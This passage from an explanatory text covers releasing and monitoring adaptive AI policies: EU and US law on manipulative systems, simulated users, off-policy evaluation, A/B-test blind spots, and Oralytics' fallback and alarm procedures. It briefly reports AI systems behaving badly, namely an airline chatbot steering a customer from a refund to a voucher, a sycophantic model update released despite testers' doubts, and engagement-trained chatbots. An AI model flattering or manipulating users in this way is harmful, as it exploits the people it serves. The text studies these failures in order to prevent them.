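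Switching adaptation off could mean that the system stops learning from someone but keeps using what it has already learned about them, or that it returns them to a standard policy. With full pooling, as in Oralytics, a person's data continues to affect everyone else's prompts unless the team recalculates the model without it. If the standard policy works badly, people may accept adaptation only because they have no good alternative.

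A policy can look better than it is when users opt out. If 100 of 1,000 users are annoyed and 50 of them switch the system off, the share of remaining users who are annoyed falls to 5.3% from 10%, although the policy hasn't improved. Designers should count the people who leave when they evaluate a policy.

Guests, housemates and passers-by may have no switch to control a system that affects them. *FaiR-IoT* counts a failure when the simulated car comes within seven metres of the one ahead without a warning, so its reward reflects the safety of the driver in front. The reward leaves out the safety of a driver behind, who might hit the car if it brakes for a false alarm. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, mentions research on service robots that aims to treat everyone they affect fairly, but people can be treated fairly without having consented. A thermostat that any occupant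 can override, or a system that deletes data about guests, gives these people some control without needing an account.

### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth concerns AI-generated sexual images and took effect on December 2, 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) reported. Two of the earlier bans could apply to learned policies: the ban on harmful manipulation and deception, and the ban on harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities.

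The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains when the manipulation ban applies to a system on the market or in use:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort behaviour substantially, so that people make decisions they would not otherwise have made.
- The changed behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

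The ban also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The harm can be financial, physical or psychological, and it can fall on someone other than the user.

The ban does not require the manipulation to be intentional, so a company can't defend itself simply by showing that training produced the behaviour and no programmer asked for it. According to the Commission's guidelines, however, the ban does not apply if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken appropriate precautions.

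The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only those due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It does not cover gullibility, although the manipulation ban may still apply. The airline chatbot that steered a customer short of money from a refund to a voucher would be exploiting their economic situation, but the loss of $270 might not count as significant harm. Many such small harms could escape the ban, even though the guidelines consider scale and cumulative effects. Open persuasion with accurate information is legal, as is a music service that detects people's moods and recommends songs to match, as long as it doesn't recommend too much depressing music.

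National authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory points out that the Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the courts may interpret the prohibitions differently.

The EU's Digital Services Act deals with recommendations more directly. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling, though this version doesn't have to be the default. A feed without profiling can still promote whatever gets the most clicks overall, so the option limits personalisation more than it limits the pursuit of engagement. The Act also bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate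 users.

EU data protection law also requires companies to process personal data fairly, but these rules may become looser. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that EU governments agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position that would make it easier to train AI on personal data.

In the United States, several of the most relevant rules are state laws, and those on feeds focus on children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, as passed in 2024, restrict feeds that use a minor's personal data to choose what to show, unless a parent consents. Both allow exceptions, such as posts from accounts the child has chosen to follow, and neither restricts personalised feeds for adults. The industry group NetChoice has challenged the Californian law in court.

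California and New York both passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. California's SB 243 requires operators to say that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. New York's law also requires a procedure for suicidal thoughts, and operators must regularly remind users of all ages that they are not talking to a human. Neither law restricts the reward used in training, so a company can meet these requirements with a chatbot trained to make people come back.

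## Testing a policy before release and watching it in use

A company can obey all of these laws and still release a policy that leaves its users worse off. It can check for this beforehand by trying the policy on simulated users, reanalysing records of earlier decisions or giving the policy to a random share of real users. Each method misses some kinds of harm, so the company also has to watch the policy once it is in use.

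### Building simulated users

A simulated user is a program that reacts to a policy in place of a person. Trella and colleagues built simulated participants for Oralytics, each of which is a small statistical model. Given the person's situation and the app's action, the model first draws whether the person brushes and then for how many seconds. The simulated participants did not brush at 47.3% of decision times, close to the real figure of 47.7%.

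But one assumption in these models can hide harm. The team considered it nonsensical that a prompt could make someone brush less, so the models set any negative immediate effect to zero. The simulation therefore can't include someone who responds to a reminder by skipping that session.

Testing a chatbot requires simulated users that can talk, so developers usually tell a language model to play a user with a certain goal. They can also fine-tune a model on the human side of recorded conversations, so that it learns to predict what the person wrote next. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) adds two stages. The model learns from notes in which real users explained why they sent each message, and then learns to reproduce 13 habits found in real conversations, such as changing the requirements partway through or not answering a clarifying question.

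Simulation makes extensive training affordable. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask useful questions before generating an image. Training used up to 76,800 simulated conversations, in 300 rounds of 256. In their later study with people, a conversation took about seven minutes and participants earned $12 an hour. At those rates, training with people would have taken about 9,000 hours, cost over $100,000 and exposed participants to the assistant's worst early versions.

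### Where simulated users go wrong

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from a benchmark that normally uses simulated customers. The same AI agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were easier to serve because they volunteered details such as order numbers and rarely got angry. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

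Telling one simulator to behave more like the people in the study made some of its habits more realistic but lowered its overall resemblance to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four models specially trained to imitate people had the opposite error, as the agent did worse with them than with real customers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

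A simulator may also represent some people better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study on 18 retail tasks. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white Americans who speak Standard American English and 39.4% for Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English, and the gap was 19 points among people aged 55 and over. The simulated results were off by an average of 12 points for the white speakers and 20 for the Black speakers. On the full set of retail tasks, changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67% to 76%.

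The simulator also mispredicted which tasks were hard for people. People succeeded in 31% of attempts at tasks where the simulated customers had always failed, and in 39% where the simulated customers had succeeded 60% of the time. Part of this mismatch is probably chance, because the team sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs of each. A task with a true success rate of 30% would fail all five runs about 17% of the time.

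### From simulated users to real ones

A policy trained on an unrealistic simulator can learn skills that only work there. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of one small assistant that differed only in the simulator used to train them. One simulator was a language model playing a user, and another was the same model after fine-tuning on real conversations.

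The first copy's score from language-model judges rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when it was tested with the role-playing simulator used to train it. In a separate test, 283 people worked on writing tasks with pairs of assistants and chose the better reply at each turn. They preferred the first copy to the untrained assistant 51% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the copy trained on the fine-tuned simulator 58% of the time. A developer who had tested the first copy only with the role-playing simulator would have seen a 20-point gain that people didn't notice.

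Testing on a different simulator would have given some warning. With one fine-tuned on later conversations, which neither copy had encountered, the first copy scored 73.0 and the second 82.8. Phan and colleagues also tested agents with nine unfamiliar simulators. Agents trained with their simulator did better on all nine than agents trained with GPT-5.5 playing the user. This is encouraging, but the nine simulators may share faults that only a test with people would reveal.

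More varied simulated users may also help. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a program that writes personalities for simulated customers, such as a distracted commuter or someone reluctant to share private details. Readers judged these customers to be human 80.4% of the time, about as often as they did real ones. An agent fine-tuned partly on conversations with them completed 36.4% of tasks with real people, compared with 29.5% for one trained only on the standard simulated customers. The study had 36 participants and 239 chats. If the chats were split evenly, the margin of error on the 6.9-point difference is about plus or minus 12 points, so the gain could be due to chance. A language model also suggested what participants might say next, so they are a less independent check on the agent.

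The assistant that asks questions about images gives clearer evidence that simulated practice can carry over to real people. Pranav and colleagues asked 76 people to recreate photographs by writing a request and answering as many questions as they liked, up to 15. Over 456 rounds, people answered an average of 2.8 questions from the trained assistant and 4.9 from the untrained one, yet the trained assistant's images were closer to the photographs. Its lead in similarity was 0.014 to 0.034, depending on the measure, compared with 0.040 to 0.195 in simulation. Participants' requests were already detailed, with a median of 74 words, so the assistant probably had less to discover.

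This simulator was also a prompted language model, but its task was easier than that of the simulator that failed in Suh's experiment. It had a full description of the image and only had to answer questions about it truthfully. The reward was the share of deliberately withheld details that the assistant recovered, so it didn't depend on a judge's impression of the conversation. The simulator modelled patience less realistically. Its impatient version stopped after a number of questions that was drawn in advance, however good the questions were, whereas real people stopped sooner with the better assistant. Pranav and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough.

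### Estimating a new policy from old decisions

Records of real people's reactions avoid a simulator's errors, but they show what happened under the old policy. *Importance weighting* corrects for this by giving each recorded decision the weight

w = probability of the action under the new policy / probability under the old policy

and averaging the rewards multiplied by their weights. Suppose the old policy sent a reminder with probability 0.2 in a certain context, and the new one would send it with probability 0.6. A recorded reminder gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and a decision not to send gets 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

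| Recorded action | Number of decisions | Average brushing | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 20 | 80 seconds | 3 |
| No reminder | 80 | 60 seconds | 0.5 |

The old policy averaged 64 seconds. The estimated average for the new one, calculated without anyone having used it, is (20 × 3 × 80 + 80 × 0.5 × 60) / 100 = 72 seconds.

The estimate becomes unstable when the old policy rarely took an action that the new one favours. If the old policy sent reminders with probability 0.01, each recorded reminder has a weight of 60. One hundred decisions then contain no reminders 37% of the time, one 37% of the time and two 18% of the time. With the same brushing times, these cases give estimates of about 24, 72 and 120 seconds. A common measure of the information in weighted data, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 50 effective decisions out of 100 in the first example and about 3 in this one. If the old policy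 never sent a reminder, weighting the data cannot show what effect a reminder would have had.

Keeping probabilities away from 0 and 1 limits this problem. If every action has a probability of at least p, no weight can exceed 1/p. The 10% minimum for sending a suggestion in HeartSteps caps the weight of a suggestion at 10. In LowSalt4Life 2, the salt-reduction trial, Gonzalez and colleagues capped the chance of a reminder at 95%, so a decision not to send one has a weight of at most 20. A guaranteed minimum probability is acceptable for a reminder but not for a dangerous drug dose, so some policies can't be evaluated this way.

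The weights also depend on accurate records. If the true probability of a reminder was 0.1 but it was logged as 0.2, the weight will be 3 when it should be 6. Gonzalez and colleagues therefore grouped decisions by their intended probability and checked how often the app had actually sent a reminder. Three groups differed significantly from the plan, but the team considered this acceptable. Twitter's records omit unsent notifications, so they could not have supported this method.

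Delayed effects are much harder to estimate, because the weights for successive decisions multiply. Suppose the old policy sent a prompt half the time and the new one would always send it. With two decisions a day, only about one recorded week in 16,384 (2¹⁴) would match the new policy throughout. Weighting each decision separately avoids this problem, but it ignores that people tire of the prompts over time.

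### What a live comparison can miss

In an A/B test, a company assigns users at random to the old or the new policy and compares the results. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the policy is the likely cause of any clear difference between them. But the test covers only the outcomes the company measures and the period in which it measures them.

Slow harms can appear after that period ends. For example, a policy might raise each user's activity by 2% at once but make 1% of users leave every month from the third month on. A one-month test would show a 2% gain, but after a year total activity would be about 8% lower than under the old policy. Keeping a small random group on the old policy for a year would reveal the loss. If the new policy keeps learning, though, this comparison measures the combined effect of every version used that year rather than the current version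 alone.

An average over all users can hide a large effect on a small group. Suppose a policy raises the share of users who complain from 5% to 6%. An A/B test needs about 8,100 people on each policy for an 80% chance of detecting this. The whole rise may come from 2% of users, whose complaint rate has jumped from 5% to 55%. If the company knew which users were affected, testing 20 of them on each policy would be enough, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about that many. Complaints may not rise at all when a policy exploits people who approve of what harms them.

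A new policy can harm people outside the test without changing either group's results, as when a car's new driving policy frightens pedestrians. Users can also affect each other. If the new policy saves its own passengers two minutes by cutting in front of cars with the old one, and delays those cars by a minute each, the test shows a three-minute advantage. That advantage could vanish once every car has the new policy. Assigning whole towns or households instead of individuals captures more of these effects, provided the company also measures what happens to everyone else there. This method needs a larger test, because people who live together have similar results. For households of three with a correlation of 0.5 between members, the test needs 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 times as many people.

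### Oralytics' fallback procedures

Software faults can harm people even if the policy itself is sound. To limit this harm, the Oralytics team prepared three fallback procedures.

The first is a schedule stored on the phone. Every morning, the system chooses actions for the next 70 days, and the phone downloads them when the participant opens the app. If no new schedule arrives, the phone follows the last one. Choices for the first day use current data. Those for the rest of the first two weeks reuse the latest brushing figures and assume that the participant hasn't opened the app. After the first two weeks, each prompt has a fixed 50% chance of being sent.

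If the system can't build a schedule, the second procedure sets the chance of a prompt to 50% for every decision the schedule would have covered. The third stores malformed or incomplete data but doesn't use it to update the policy. Trella and colleagues list seven faults during the main trial, which together triggered all three procedures.

| Fault | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
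| Algorithm's server down (twice, on two days each time) | 23 and 24 | Last stored schedule |
| Algorithm unable to read its database (three times) | 1, 1 and 5 | 50% chance of each prompt |
| Missing data on app use (two periods) | 1 in each | Data kept out of updates |

Researchers can also still use decisions made by a 50% choice in later analyses, because the probability is known. This method is suitable only when both actions are safe, so a robot that loses its sensors should stop rather than choose at random.

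### Monitoring a policy that keeps learning

Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, describe how the Oralytics team noticed such faults. Their system sorts problems by severity:

- *Red* problems threaten participants or the scientific value of the data, for example if the algorithm selects far too many prompts or the database stops saving. Engineers get an email at once.
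- *Yellow* problems stop the algorithm from learning or personalising. Engineers also get an email, but the fallbacks give them more time.
- *Green* problems need a record so that researchers can allow for them in the final analysis.

The automatic checks caught a yellow problem when data on one participant's app use failed to arrive. As more people joined the trial, the algorithm had begun to exceed the limit on data requests per minute and was receiving empty replies. The engineers fixed this by making the requests more efficient.

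Staff found another fault themselves when the dashboard showed that only a small fraction of participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the program that passed its schedules to the phones didn't wait long enough for them and sent some participants blank ones. Engineers fixed it the next business day. A blank schedule probably replaced the one stored on the phone, in which case the first fallback couldn't help. The team classed this as a green problem, although the people affected were missing their prompts. Checks need to cover what reaches people as well as what the algorithm chooses.

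By spring 2024, the system had recorded no red problem caused by the algorithm. But the engineering fault that spoiled seven people's data damaged the trial's scientific value. That meets the system's criterion for red, regardless of where in the software the fault began.

LowSalt4Life 2 had a similar system. Gonzalez and colleagues checked that each participant's policy updated on time and compared the results with their own calculations on a separate computer. They found that software updates had disrupted data collection and fixed the problem within days. Without the checks, they might have learned of it only after the trial.

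Both systems mainly check whether the algorithm does what its designers intended. A policy could pass nearly all of these checks and still annoy everyone who uses it, so a fuller plan also has to measure how people are doing.

### A monitoring plan

A company running a reminder app could build such a plan from five parts, beginning with *signals independent of the reward*. If the reward is whether people open the app, the company could also ask a random sample each month whether the reminders help. Zhou and colleagues found that the benchmark's automatic reward often disagreed with the agent's users. The users judged that 71% of the conversations it had marked as failures had succeeded, and that 33% of those it had marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. Some users may have been wrong, since they couldn't see the agent's database. The most useful extra signals are therefore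 ones whose errors have different causes from the reward's.

The plan should also report results by subgroup, including people who have left, and compare them with the results before release. Seshadri and colleagues found an 11-point gap between speakers of two dialects, which an overall success rate of 45% would have hidden.

*Stopping thresholds* specify which measurements should lead the company to stop using a policy. Suppose 20 of the app's 1,000 users mark a reminder as unwelcome on a normal day. By chance alone, the number would reach 29 or more about once a month, but 34 or more only about once a year. If the true rate doubled, the count would reach a threshold of 34 on the first day about 85% of the time. If the rate rose by only a quarter, the count would reach 34 on about one day in 20. The monthly total would rise from about 600 to 750, far beyond normal variation, so the plan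 also needs a monthly threshold to detect smaller increases. The company should set both thresholds before release, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result.

*Rollback* means restoring an earlier policy. It can't undo what has already happened to people, and it requires the company to keep an earlier policy that still works with the current software. If the policy learns from all past data, the company also has to correct or remove the data that caused the fault, or the next update may bring the same behaviour back.

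Finally, the plan has to name *a person authorised to act*, with a deputy for nights and weekends. That person should be able to halt the policy without first proving what went wrong, and their promotion shouldn't depend on the measure the policy is raising. Oralytics staff checked the number of prompts every day and contacted the engineers if it went outside set limits. At OpenAI, some testers sensed a problem with the sycophantic update, but the company released it anyway.

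The evidence for these parts is uneven.

| Part of the plan | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Independent signals | Zhou and colleagues show that rewards and users often disagree, but not that extra signals prevent harm |
| Results by subgroup | Seshadri and colleagues found a large gap that an average would hide |
| Fault alarms and fallbacks | Both worked on real faults in Oralytics, and alarms did in LowSalt4Life 2, but neither trial had a comparison without them |
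| Stopping thresholds | Statistical calculation only; the right levels depend on the app |
| Rollback | OpenAI restored its earlier model in about a day, after the update had already reached users |
| A person authorised to act | Individual cases, such as the staff who noticed the blank schedules |
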